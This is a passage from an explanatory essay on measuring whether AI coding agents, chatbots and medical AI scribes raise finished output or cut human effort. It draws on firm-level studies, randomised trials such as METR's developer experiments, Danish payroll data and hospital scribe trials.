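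Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, thinks both sides are arguing about the wrong thing. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026) argues that teams have used code review for many jobs that it does badly. By the time a reviewer suggests another approach, somebody has already built the first one. A junior engineer learns more from working beside an experienced colleague than from reading that colleague's finished code. She would have people design together before the agent starts, automate checks for formatting and known security problems, and keep human review for exceptions, such as major architectural changes, changes that cross a security boundary, and anything the team feels unsure about.

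Laycock was replying to Brian Houck of DX, a company that measures developer productivity. Houck worries that people will understand their software less and less if review disappears, because review is how teams share knowledge and teach newcomers. Laycock shares the worry but doubts that compulsory pull requests do much to prevent this. That doubt seems right when a reviewer skims 700 lines, but less so when a team stops reviewing and never holds the design sessions, which are easier to cancel than a review that blocks a merge.

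Designing together also takes time. If two people spent an hour together on the gift card fix, they would use two person-hours, compared with the 35 minutes that Dana's note and one review took. For a large change, designing together could easily save more time in rework than it takes, but for a small one it probably wouldn't. Reviewing only the exceptions requires people to recognise them. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

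## Testing whether more agent output becomes more finished work

Suppose the analyst at the heat pump firm uses agents to draft five market reports in the time one used to take. The manager still has time to check only one, and the board still reads only one. The firm has four more drafts than before and the same number of finished reports.

Pass-through is the share of a percentage gain at one stage of production that reaches finished output. If drafts rise by 400% and finished reports by 40%, pass-through is 10%. Calculating it requires counting finished output, but output from the early stages is the easiest to count.

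### Which counts mislead

Lines of code are the worst measure of finished work, because agents tend to write more lines for the same job and the code may never be used. Commits are slightly better, but a developer who saves changes twice as often makes twice as many commits without doing more work. A pull request is at least a complete proposal, but some never merge, and an agent can easily split one change into five.

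Completed issues are closer to what a company wants, since each issue describes something that somebody asked for. But if the gift card fix gets older cards wrong, the programmer opens a second issue to repair it, and the team counts two completed issues for one working fix. A team can also raise its count by writing smaller issues. Releases, which are new versions for people to install, come later in the process, but some teams release every day and others twice a year. Usage is probably the closest measure of the software's value, although it takes months to build up and depends on much besides the code.

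### Coding agents at 655 firms

Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, follow work from the first line of code to the finished task. They use records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The newest version of their study, dated November 14, covers 655 firms, 720,542 engineers and 445 million logged events between January 2021 and August 2026. Woodruff (2026) summarizes the results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

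The firms started using agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton can compare firms that had adopted them with firms that hadn't yet. For example, if one firm adopts agents in March, its completed issues might rise from 100 a month to 115 by August. Over the same period, a firm that doesn't adopt them until September might go from 100 to 105. The estimated effect of the agents would be 10 issues a month, which is the first firm's increase of 15 minus the second firm's increase of 5.

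That assumes both firms would otherwise have grown at a similar rate. Chen and Stratton argue that a firm's start date depends largely on how long its security checks, legal approval and trials take, and that these delays have little to do with growth. This is plausible, though a firm expecting a busy year might hurry its approvals.

| Measure | Change after a firm adopts agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
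| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Completed issues | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time waiting for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |

Code grew about three times as much as finished work, and completed issues grew about 38% as much as pull requests. Chen and Stratton call the rise in completed issues "borderline", so an effect close to zero is hard to exclude. Autocomplete and other earlier AI assistants had essentially no effect on completed issues.

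The August version of the study covered 718 firms, with data up to March. It found 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests but no significant rise in completed issues, ruling out a gain of more than 12%. The November estimate is higher than 12%, but the two versions don't necessarily conflict, because the later one includes five more months of data and a different set of firms. It was too early in August to treat 12% as a lasting limit on what agents can do for a firm.

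In the August version, Chen and Stratton also checked whether issues had become bigger, since that would hide a gain in output. They trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer and found no change in the average. Firms also didn't finish the same work with noticeably fewer people. The study ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but for engineers alone it could only rule out a fall of more than 13.8%.

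These percentages cover whole firms, including engineers who rarely use agents, so the effect on someone who uses them often is probably larger. All the firms pay for engineering analytics, and Woodruff suspects that they are more disciplined than most.

### Why reviews take longer

Higher volume could explain the 59.9% longer wait. With 35.7% more pull requests and roughly the same number of reviewers, waiting times should rise faster than the number of submissions, as they do in any busy queue. Volume doesn't explain the extra comments, since overloaded reviewers would more likely leave fewer.

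More comments could mean that the drafts are worse. Chen and Stratton reported in August that a larger share of changes needed revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary of their August version, adds that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed flat. If so, larger pull requests don't explain the increase, and worse drafts are a plausible cause.

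But stricter reviewing would produce the same pattern. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed said their company began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-written code after such code caused outages. Amazon's retail arm introduced a similar rule. Changes wait longer when fewer people can approve them, and a senior reviewer may object to things that a colleague would have let through. Pipeline Mag quotes a junior engineer whose project had only one authorised approver, who could look at the work about once a week.

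Reviewers may also be leaving more comments partly because acting on them now takes so little effort. A reviewer who would once have ignored a clumsy function may mention it if an agent can rewrite it in a minute. AI reviewers probably add some comments too, since 79.1% of the firms use them, but people still do most of the reviewing and commenting.

Woodruff thinks the figures show reviewers catching bad work. Days earlier, he had written that when teams get much more code to review, most approve it unread and more of what they ship breaks. The study changed his mind because reviews got longer and bug reports per developer didn't rise significantly. He also notes that a bug report is very different from an outage, and the study has no data on outages.

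The right remedy depends on the cause. More reviewers would shorten a queue caused by volume, while better instructions and author self-review would help with weak drafts. If one person has to approve everything, the firm could let someone else approve the safer changes. Pipeline Mag concludes that adding reviewers may treat the wrong cause, which seems too strong, since weak drafts also take up reviewers' time. A firm could find out which problem it has by giving reviewers an unlabelled mix of old and new changes of similar size and comparing how many real faults they find in each group.

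Hiring may not add much capacity quickly. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. The heat pump firm could hire a second manager tomorrow, but that person would need months to learn what the board cares about.

The comments and longer reviews at companies are hard to reconcile with Bodkin and colleagues' finding that people left fewer comments per pull request than before on public projects. The difference may arise because companies are responsible for outages and can require employees to review, while volunteers can stop reviewing. The comparisons also differ, since Bodkin and colleagues describe how reviewing changed over time, while Chen and Stratton estimate how much more it changed at firms that had adopted agents.

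### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues ask the same question about individual developers. They combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. They then compared each adopter with a similar developer who was active on the same date one year earlier. They didn't compare developers within the same year because many apparent non-adopters use AI privately.

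The table gives the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. For async agents, it includes only the agents' own output, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output.

| What they counted | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Async agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
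| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

The paper adds across each row to get its headline figures for developers who use all three kinds of tool: about 180% more commits, about 50% more projects contributed to and about 30% more releases. No single group of developers shows those totals, because the autocomplete users adopted it in 2022 and the agent users adopted agents in 2025. The release total also includes no contribution from async agents, which can't publish a release by themselves.

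The 20% rise in releases among users of supervised agents varies a lot by tool. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while users of GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex showed almost no change. Demirer and colleagues suggest that Claude Code may have attracted more skilled developers, so the tool may account for only part of the increase. The release figures also exclude most developers, because they cover only those who published at least one release in the weeks before adoption.

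The figures average each developer's percentage gain, which makes them look large. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. The study found a similar pattern, with supervised agents raising commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. A company full of professionals who already commit often should expect a gain nearer 62%, which may be one reason Chen and Stratton's estimates are so much smaller.

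People may also adopt a tool just as they start a burst of work, which would make the tool appear to cause the burst. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on a paid GitHub subscription that had no AI features and on Docker, a tool for packaging software. Commits jumped after people adopted either one, but the jump soon faded, leaving a 23% rise for Docker and, by their account, no lasting effect for the subscription. Timing may therefore explain some of the 109%, but probably not most of it.

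Agents' wordiness can't explain the whole pattern either. It inflates lines of code but not releases, and autocomplete users showed the same decline from stage to stage even though they accepted each suggestion themselves. The average commit didn't shrink after adoption, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller commits.

### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues then looked at software released to users. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google's Play Store, a long decline in new apps ended and partly reversed. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

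Total use of new apps didn't rise. The study added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. This total was flat or falling in all three stores that had more new apps. On the App Store, the share of new apps that got fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues say this also rules out the possibility that the new apps suit particular people better without adding to total use, but the figures don't support so strong a conclusion. The number of apps with some audience apparently grew even though the share fell. When 40,000 apps appear in a month and 21% reach ten ratings, 8,400 have found a small audience, compared with 14,000 when 100,000 appear and 14% reach ten.

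Three months is also a short time for people to discover an app, and an app built for a family or a football club can be useful without ten ratings. The stores also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which may be where agents help most. Still, if agents had already led to many widely used new apps, they should have shown up in the store data.

The results were different for books. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that AI tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025. Average quality fell, but many of the extra books found small audiences, which together added up to a real benefit. Readers can put down a bad book after ten pages without needing a reviewer.

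### How a large gain shrinks

To explain why gains shrink from stage to stage, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human work, such as reading, integrating and deciding. If the earlier stage produces A times as much as before and the human work stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

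The parameter θ (theta) measures how much a stage's output depends on the work it receives. At θ = 0.5, a 1% increase in incoming work raises the stage's output by about 0.5%. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily extra incoming work can make up for scarce human effort. Extra drafts can largely replace review when σ is above 1, but not when it is below 1. When σ is 0, the stage's output is tied to the amount of human work, so extra drafts don't increase it.

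Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, chosen for illustration, and A is 2.8, to match the 180% rise in commits, then 0.5 × 2.8^−3 + 0.5 is about 0.523. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.24, so the next stage produces 24% more.

If the earlier stage could produce unlimited output, the first term would disappear and leave 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26. Increasing the amount of code from 2.8 times to infinity would therefore raise the gain only from 24% to 26%. With σ = 1, the 2.8-fold increase would produce a 67% gain at the next stage, and the gain would have no upper limit as code output grew.

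With the study's own, more generous estimate of θ, about 0.75, a 2.8-fold increase gives 52% more at the next stage, and an unlimited increase gives 59% more. But code has to pass through five such steps to become a release, so the next table applies the formula repeatedly, first to autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code and then to unlimited code.

| Stage | Measured with autocomplete | Formula | Formula with unlimited code |
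|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | +50.8% | +54.5% | +58.7% |
| Commits | +35.9% | +30.2% | +31.7% |
| Pull requests | +11.0% | +19.2% | +20.0% |
| Projects worked on | +13.6% | +13.0% | +13.5% |
| Releases | +10.2% | +9.1% | +9.5% |

By this calculation, autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the extra releases that faster typing could produce. Demirer and colleagues chose θ and σ to match these same five measurements, so the good fit isn't strong evidence for the model. They call the model highly stylized and don't claim to have identified how software production works.

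Agents offer a better test of the formula. Supervised agents raised lines of code by 741%, which the formula predicts would increase releases by only 9%, but releases rose by 20%. Demirer and colleagues take the difference as a sign that agents also help at later stages, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer. That may be right, but the formula could also be wrong.

### What would loosen the limit

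The formula holds human work fixed, so the most direct way to raise the ceiling is to put more effort into the later stage. In the θ = 0.5 example, if reviewing capacity rises by 20%, the 2.8-fold increase in code yields 47% more output instead of 24%, which is much more than unlimited code would yield without the added reviewing capacity.

In the November version of their paper, Chen and Stratton estimate that firms spent 22.7% less labour on coding and 43.4% more on review. The number of completed issues rose by much less than review labour, so some of the extra review may have gone into correcting weaker drafts.

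Better drafts would also help. In Demirer and colleagues' model, each unit of AI output needs a certain amount of review before it counts, and better output needs less. Dana's handoff note and a reliable set of tests similarly let the same reviewer review more changes.

AI can also do more of the later work itself. Gains made near the end of the chain shrink less because they pass through fewer stages. According to the table, a direct 20% increase in pull requests would add as many releases as unlimited code would. Async agents already increase pull requests more than commits, because they open pull requests themselves. If software could take over a stage completely, as Meta's does for some routine changes, human effort would no longer limit that stage.

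Mert Demirer told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people do because AI isn't yet good at them. Those bottlenecks should shrink as the tools improve. The agents in the study date from 2025, and among early users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after a new model, Opus 4.5, appeared that November. But commits come near the start of the chain, and people still have to decide what to build, such as whether the shop should offer gift cards.

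*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard) describes a field experiment on firm performance and draws a similar lesson for businesses. Giving employees AI tools speeds up individual tasks but may barely change the company's results if the slowest step doesn't get faster, so a firm has to learn where to use them.

Chen and Stratton's November version ends by simulating how much the slowest step could affect output. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031, or roughly 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4% over the same period, or roughly 35% a year. Both figures depend on the model and on five years of assumptions, so they are better read as a reason to work on review than as forecasts.

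Woodruff worries about what executives will do with the larger number. A company can speed up review with smaller changes and better tests, or it can raise the threshold for automatic approval and set a target for merge times. Both approaches reduce the time to approval, but with the second it may take months to discover that nobody understood the changes.

### Pull requests that merge in minutes

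However, Watanabe and colleagues found that half of Codex's completed pull requests in public projects were open for little more than a minute. The median human change in Google's records took nearly four hours. If agents' work merges that much faster, it's hard to see a bottleneck.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 9,428 agent pull requests in 489 popular Python projects and found that developers had merged 77% of them. The rate ranged from 38% for Devin to 90% for Codex, which produced nearly two thirds of the pull requests. Without Codex, the merge rate was about 55%. In a comparison of 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of merged human ones, the agents' were no more likely to introduce bugs.

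Task selection could account for much of this. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers mostly give agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, and that narrow tasks generally have higher merge rates. Suppose people's small changes merge in 1 hour and their large ones in 20, while agents' take 1.5 and 25. Agents' changes take longer at both sizes, but if 90% of them are small and only 40% of people's are, the average is 3.9 hours for agents and 12.4 for people.

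Many agent pull requests also merge without any review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that sometimes skip review. In those projects, 69% of agents' pull requests that changed tests went unreviewed, as did 41% of those that reorganised code and 25% of those that fixed bugs. For people's pull requests, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. Teams seem to choose which agent changes to review based on risk. An author may also have read the agent's work before opening the pull request, and that review would not be counted.

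A few projects may have a large influence on the averages too. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) found 25,264 agent pull requests across 2,361 projects, with intensive use concentrated in a small subset. If those projects already merged everything quickly before they had agents, their speed is weak evidence of the agents' effect. The comparison of bug rates also has a selection problem. It covers only merged work, and reviewers may have rejected the worst of the agents' changes, as Woodruff thinks they did at the 655 firms.

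Following the same developers over time avoids some of these problems. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) tracked 669 developers before and after agents were introduced to their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers in projects with no agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends. Agents did appear to lengthen pull request descriptions by 76.8% and improve testing somewhat.

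Awan's comparison group may have included AI users, however. Demirer and colleagues checked GitHub's internal records for November 2025 and found that public activity revealed only 24% of the people using its async agent. If developers in the comparison projects also used AI without leaving public traces, AI could have caused part of the wider trend.

Even a fair comparison of merge times wouldn't show how much a project finishes. An agent's small fix can merge in a minute while a colleague's large change waits an extra week for the same reviewer. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) notes that a high acceptance rate for individual pull requests may not lead to lasting gains for the project, particularly if quality declines over the following months. Work can also continue after a merge. The gift card fix could merge in a minute, and the bookkeeper could still be looking for missing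 cents two weeks later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) studies such follow-up fixes and who makes them.

### Hypotheses waiting to be tested

In scientific research, too, if AI makes it easier to think of hypotheses, the bottleneck may move to testing and checking them, since an idea that takes an afternoon to produce may take a year to test in the laboratory.

A longer list of untested hypotheses isn't necessarily a bad sign, though. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a year and now has fifty to choose from instead of twenty, the ten it picks may be better. The number of tested hypotheses wouldn't show that improvement because it would still be ten, and the rise in untested ones would look like a problem.

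### Running the test in one organisation

A company can borrow Chen and Stratton's design by letting teams start using agents at different times. Choosing the order at random is better than asking for volunteers, because teams that volunteer may have been about to speed up anyway. Before the first team starts, the company has to decide what counts as finished. For the online shop, it could be an issue whose change has been live for 60 days without needing repair. For the heat pump firm, it could be a report that the board used and nobody had to correct.

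Most teams are too small to detect the effect on their own. If a team completes 20 issues a month, chance will typically move that number up or down by four or five. A 14% rise, about what Chen and Stratton found, is fewer than three issues. To distinguish that rise from chance, the team would need roughly 20 months of records before adoption and 20 after it, and by then it would be using different agents. Ten such teams combining their records would need about two months before and two months after.

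The heat pump firm produces a handful of reports a year and will never have enough for statistical analysis, but it can still notice if drafts are piling up on the manager's desk. Even if the number of finished reports stays the same, the agents may have been worthwhile, provided the analyst and the manager together spend fewer hours on each one.

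## Measuring whether total human effort falls

A team can add up everyone's hours over many tasks, as the heat pump firm did for its Polish report. Suppose the online shop's software team delegates 100 tasks over a few months, with these invented differences from the old way of working:

| Change | Hours |
|---|---|
| Authors spend less time on the tasks | 200 saved |
| Reviewers spend more time checking | 67 lost |
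| 15 tasks need 4 hours of rework each | 60 lost |
| Somebody keeps the agents' instructions up to date | 20 lost |
| Net saving | 53 |

Authors who look only at their own work see two hours saved per task, but the team as a whole saves about half an hour. If 30 of the tasks needed rework, the rework would take 120 hours and the team would lose 7 hours overall. The team stops saving time once just over 28 tasks need rework.

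But if 10 of the tasks would have needed four hours of rework each even when done by hand, only 20 of the 60 hours of rework are extra, and the team saves 93 hours.

The team also has to pay for the agents. At $100 an hour, 53 hours are worth $5,300, or $53 a task. One hour of agent time costs about the same at OpenAI's rate.

The largest figure in the table, the 200 hours authors saved, is also the least certain. Authors know roughly how long they spent with the agent, but they have to guess how long the task would have taken without it. If they saved 150 hours instead of 200, the team as a whole saves only 3 hours.

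### Developers who felt faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested guesses like these in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

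| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

Today's agents are far more capable, so the 19% slowdown is out of date. The more lasting result is that developers misjudged whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down, even after weeks of using them on code they knew well.

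The researchers labelled developers' activity in screen recordings at intervals of about ten seconds and had 84 usable hours. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and were idle somewhat more often. They also spent time writing prompts, about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and 4% waiting for the AI. If a task took 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that would be about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 of waiting.

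Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they threw away some of the code they had checked. One developer tried for at least an hour to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and wrote the code by hand.

The trial counted the developers' time before and after review but not the reviewers' hours, so it didn't measure net effort. Developers in both groups spent about the same time on corrections after review, and their pull requests looked similar in quality, so reviewers probably didn't have much extra work.

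AI slowed developers more on tasks they already knew how to do, and did not slow them on the tasks where they expected it to help most. Someone working on unfamiliar code may therefore have saved time even with the tools of early 2025.

### When people won't work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger.

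This is because the trial missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One held back any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Other developers declined to take part at all, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed.

For example, suppose a developer has six tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and four that take five hours by hand and one hour with AI. Together, the ten tasks take 32 hours by hand and 16 with AI, so AI halves the time. If the developer submits only the first six to the trial, AI appears to make no difference.

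Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Those who used agents often worked on something else while waiting, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a 20% speedup, compared with about 6% in the full data, but its author deliberately chose assumptions that favoured AI.

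METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated from session records that seven staff members finished their Claude Code tasks in January 2026 between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without it. METR calls this a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because the figure covers only work that people gave to the agent. For example, someone who spends one hour of an eight-hour day on agent tasks that would have taken ten hours by hand gets 17 hours' worth of work done, about twice as much as before, even though the agent tasks went ten times as fast. The gain is smaller still if some of the agent tasks were not worth doing.

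### What surveys can and can't measure

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times as fast. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

The two answers differ because people do more of what AI makes easy. An analyst who used to need an hour for a chart and now needs ten minutes is six times as fast, but if she then makes six charts for a report that needed one, she has saved no time.

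Even the value estimates may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. The researchers could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

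Correcting other surveys by subtracting the 39-point gap found in the 2025 trial would be a mistake, because that gap comes from 16 people using older tools and could be larger, smaller or reversed in another job. A survey is more reliable when it asks what people did, such as how long they spent checking a colleague's report yesterday, than when it asks how long a task would have taken without AI.

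METR suggests asking managers about their staff's gains, because managers may be less biased. At the heat pump firm, that would at least mean asking the person who does the checking.

### Hours saved and hours refilled

Payroll records avoid the problem of faulty guesses, but they measure something different, namely pay and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 and linked their answers to official payroll records. The workers came from 11 occupations that AI chatbots can help with, including accounting, teaching, marketing and software development. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, the earnings and recorded hours of workers who used chatbots had changed no differently from those of similar workers who didn't. The study rules out average effects larger than 2%.

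Chatbots may still have saved time. Among users, 85% said they moved the saved time to other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. The savings were also small. TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*, describing an earlier version of the study, puts the average reported saving at 2.8%, or just over an hour in a 40-hour week. Even if everyone had used that time to go home early, recorded hours would have fallen by little more than the smallest effect the study could rule out.

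Chatbots also created work. About 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks where employers promoted chatbots, compared with 8% where employers did nothing to promote them. Reviewing AI output and making sure people used it properly accounted for 35% of the new AI-related tasks. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use.

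The Danish data end in December 2024, when few office workers had agents. Humlum and Vestergaard also cite an experiment and a survey. In the experiment, Dillon and colleagues offered Microsoft's Copilot assistant to randomly chosen workers and found that whether people used it depended heavily on their firm. An average over everyone with access therefore includes many people who may hardly have tried it. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found that most use generative AI but see little effect on employment or revenue per worker.

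A PwC survey of 4,454 executives found something similar, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Measurement Problem That Enterprises Are Finally Confronting*. Only 12% said AI had both raised revenue and cut costs, and 56% said they had gotten nothing out of it. But executives mostly see budgets, and if the analyst finishes early and spends the afternoon improving next month's presentation, the firm's costs and revenue stay the same.

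People can also spend more time on extra work than AI saved them. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) reports on eight months at a US technology company with about 200 employees. According to the article, people sped up, did more kinds of work and had longer working days, in many cases though nobody had told them to (quoted in disassociated, *Those thinking AI will reduce their workloads might be mistaken*, 2026). It also describes people running several agents at once and reviving long-postponed tasks because AI could do them in the background (quoted in Willison, 2026). Productivity rose, but so did mental fatigue. One company can't show how common this is, and people at a technology company are probably keener than most to try things.

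A team can separate these effects by tracking both total hours and hours per finished task. Suppose the shop's 100 tasks used to take 500 hours in total and now take 447. If the team fills the other 53 hours with similar work, it still works 500 hours but finishes about 112 tasks. If people also work 10% longer, it finishes 123. A manager who counts only finished tasks would credit the agents with a 23% gain, although nearly half of it came from longer days. The agents' contribution is the fall from 5 hours per task to 4.47, which is the same in all three cases.

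### AI-written visit notes

Medicine has better records because hospital software logs when a doctor opens a message or works on a note. It also has several randomised trials of AI scribes, which record a conversation between doctor and patient and draft a note that the doctor checks and corrects.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial in which 238 doctors received one of two scribes or neither. Doctors given Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group, while those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Both scribe groups used the tool in only about a third of visits, so the time saved in those visits may well have been larger. Both groups also reported occasionally finding errors that mattered clinically.

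A trial at the University of Wisconsin found a larger effect among 66 doctors and other clinicians who had volunteered to use an AI scribe. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) estimate that it saved about 20 minutes per eight-hour day, after removing a few extreme values. The quality of the notes didn't decline, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

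The doctors' logs don't include all of the time saved, because some clinicians previously had a human scribe who also spent time on each visit. As the Wisconsin health system expanded its AI scribe, the number of clinicians using virtual scribes fell from 250 to 35, and scribe costs fell by $4.4 million. A clinician who switched from a human scribe to software might spend just as long on notes as before, but total human effort would still fall.

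The largest study of the three compared more than 1,800 scribe users at five US hospital systems with 6,770 other clinicians, without random assignment. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation but only 13 fewer in the record system overall, so other work in the system may have taken up some of the saved time. Scribe users saw half an extra patient a week and worked just as much after hours. Saving 13 minutes a day adds up to 65 minutes over five days, far more than half a visit normally takes, so most of the saved time went to something the researchers haven't yet identified.

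Studies without a good comparison group can make a digital scribe look much more effective than it is. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study in which doctors with a scribe cut their time per note from 5.3 minutes to 4.8. Doctors without one went from 5.0 to 4.7 over the same period, so the scribe accounts for about 12 seconds of the 30-second improvement.

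*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that notes took 73 seconds (28%) less when doctors used a scribe. But it compared visits that doctors recorded with visits they didn't, and doctors may have used the scribe where it suited the case.

Measuring only the part of a job that AI does can also exaggerate the gain. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that an AI scribe cut documentation time by 69% in simulated visits, but the visits as a whole, including time spent checking the note, were not significantly shorter.

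### Drafted replies to patients

Doctors also get AI drafts of replies to patients' written questions, but time savings from these have been much harder to find. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) examined 10,679 replies by 122 doctors in San Diego, 52 of whom received drafts. Reading time rose by 21.8% and replies became 17.9% longer, while writing time didn't change significantly.

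Reading time ran from selecting the message to starting a reply, so it would have included reading the draft. Before the drafts arrived, doctors in one group typically took 26 seconds to read a message and 70 seconds to answer it. For them, the estimated changes would add about 6 seconds of reading and remove about 4 seconds of writing. Nobody measured how much extra time patients spent reading the longer replies.

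One of the study's examples shows why editing can take as long as writing. A patient asked about elbow pain, and the draft suggested an X-ray or physical therapy. The doctor thought an X-ray was unlikely to show much and wanted to examine the patient first. The doctor kept only the draft's opening sentence, which was about the patient's knee.

These drafts date from 2023, and later results aren't much better. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* studied 75 health workers in New York through August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply, which gave staff more to read without any benefit. Messages got a response 6.76% sooner, but that measures waiting time rather than effort, and staff took slightly more steps to handle them.

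*AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (Shryock, July 2026) describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which found that AI drafts often create more editing than they save. The researchers estimated editing time indirectly, by measuring how closely the drafts matched what doctors would write. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that adapting the AI to each doctor's way of writing reduced editing by 26%. It would be worth timing doctors as they edit to test that result.

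Doctors can like a tool that saves them no time. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot at Stanford with 162 clinicians. Physician's Weekly reports that logged reading and writing times did not change. But among the 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after, average task load scores fell from 61 to 47, and exhaustion also fell. Perhaps starting from a draft is less tiring than starting from a blank page. The clinicians who answered both surveys may also have been those who liked the drafts. An organisation can reasonably pay for easier work, but it should record that benefit separately from hours saved.

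### The strongest case for a net saving

The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where the MASAI trial measured both the work involved and what happened to patients afterwards. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned women to either that procedure or screening with AI support (Science Media Centre Spain, *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, 2026).

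Radiologists' screen-reading workload was 44% lower with AI, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. If workload means the number of readings, the average fell from two per mammogram to about 1.1, so most mammograms must have had only one reader.

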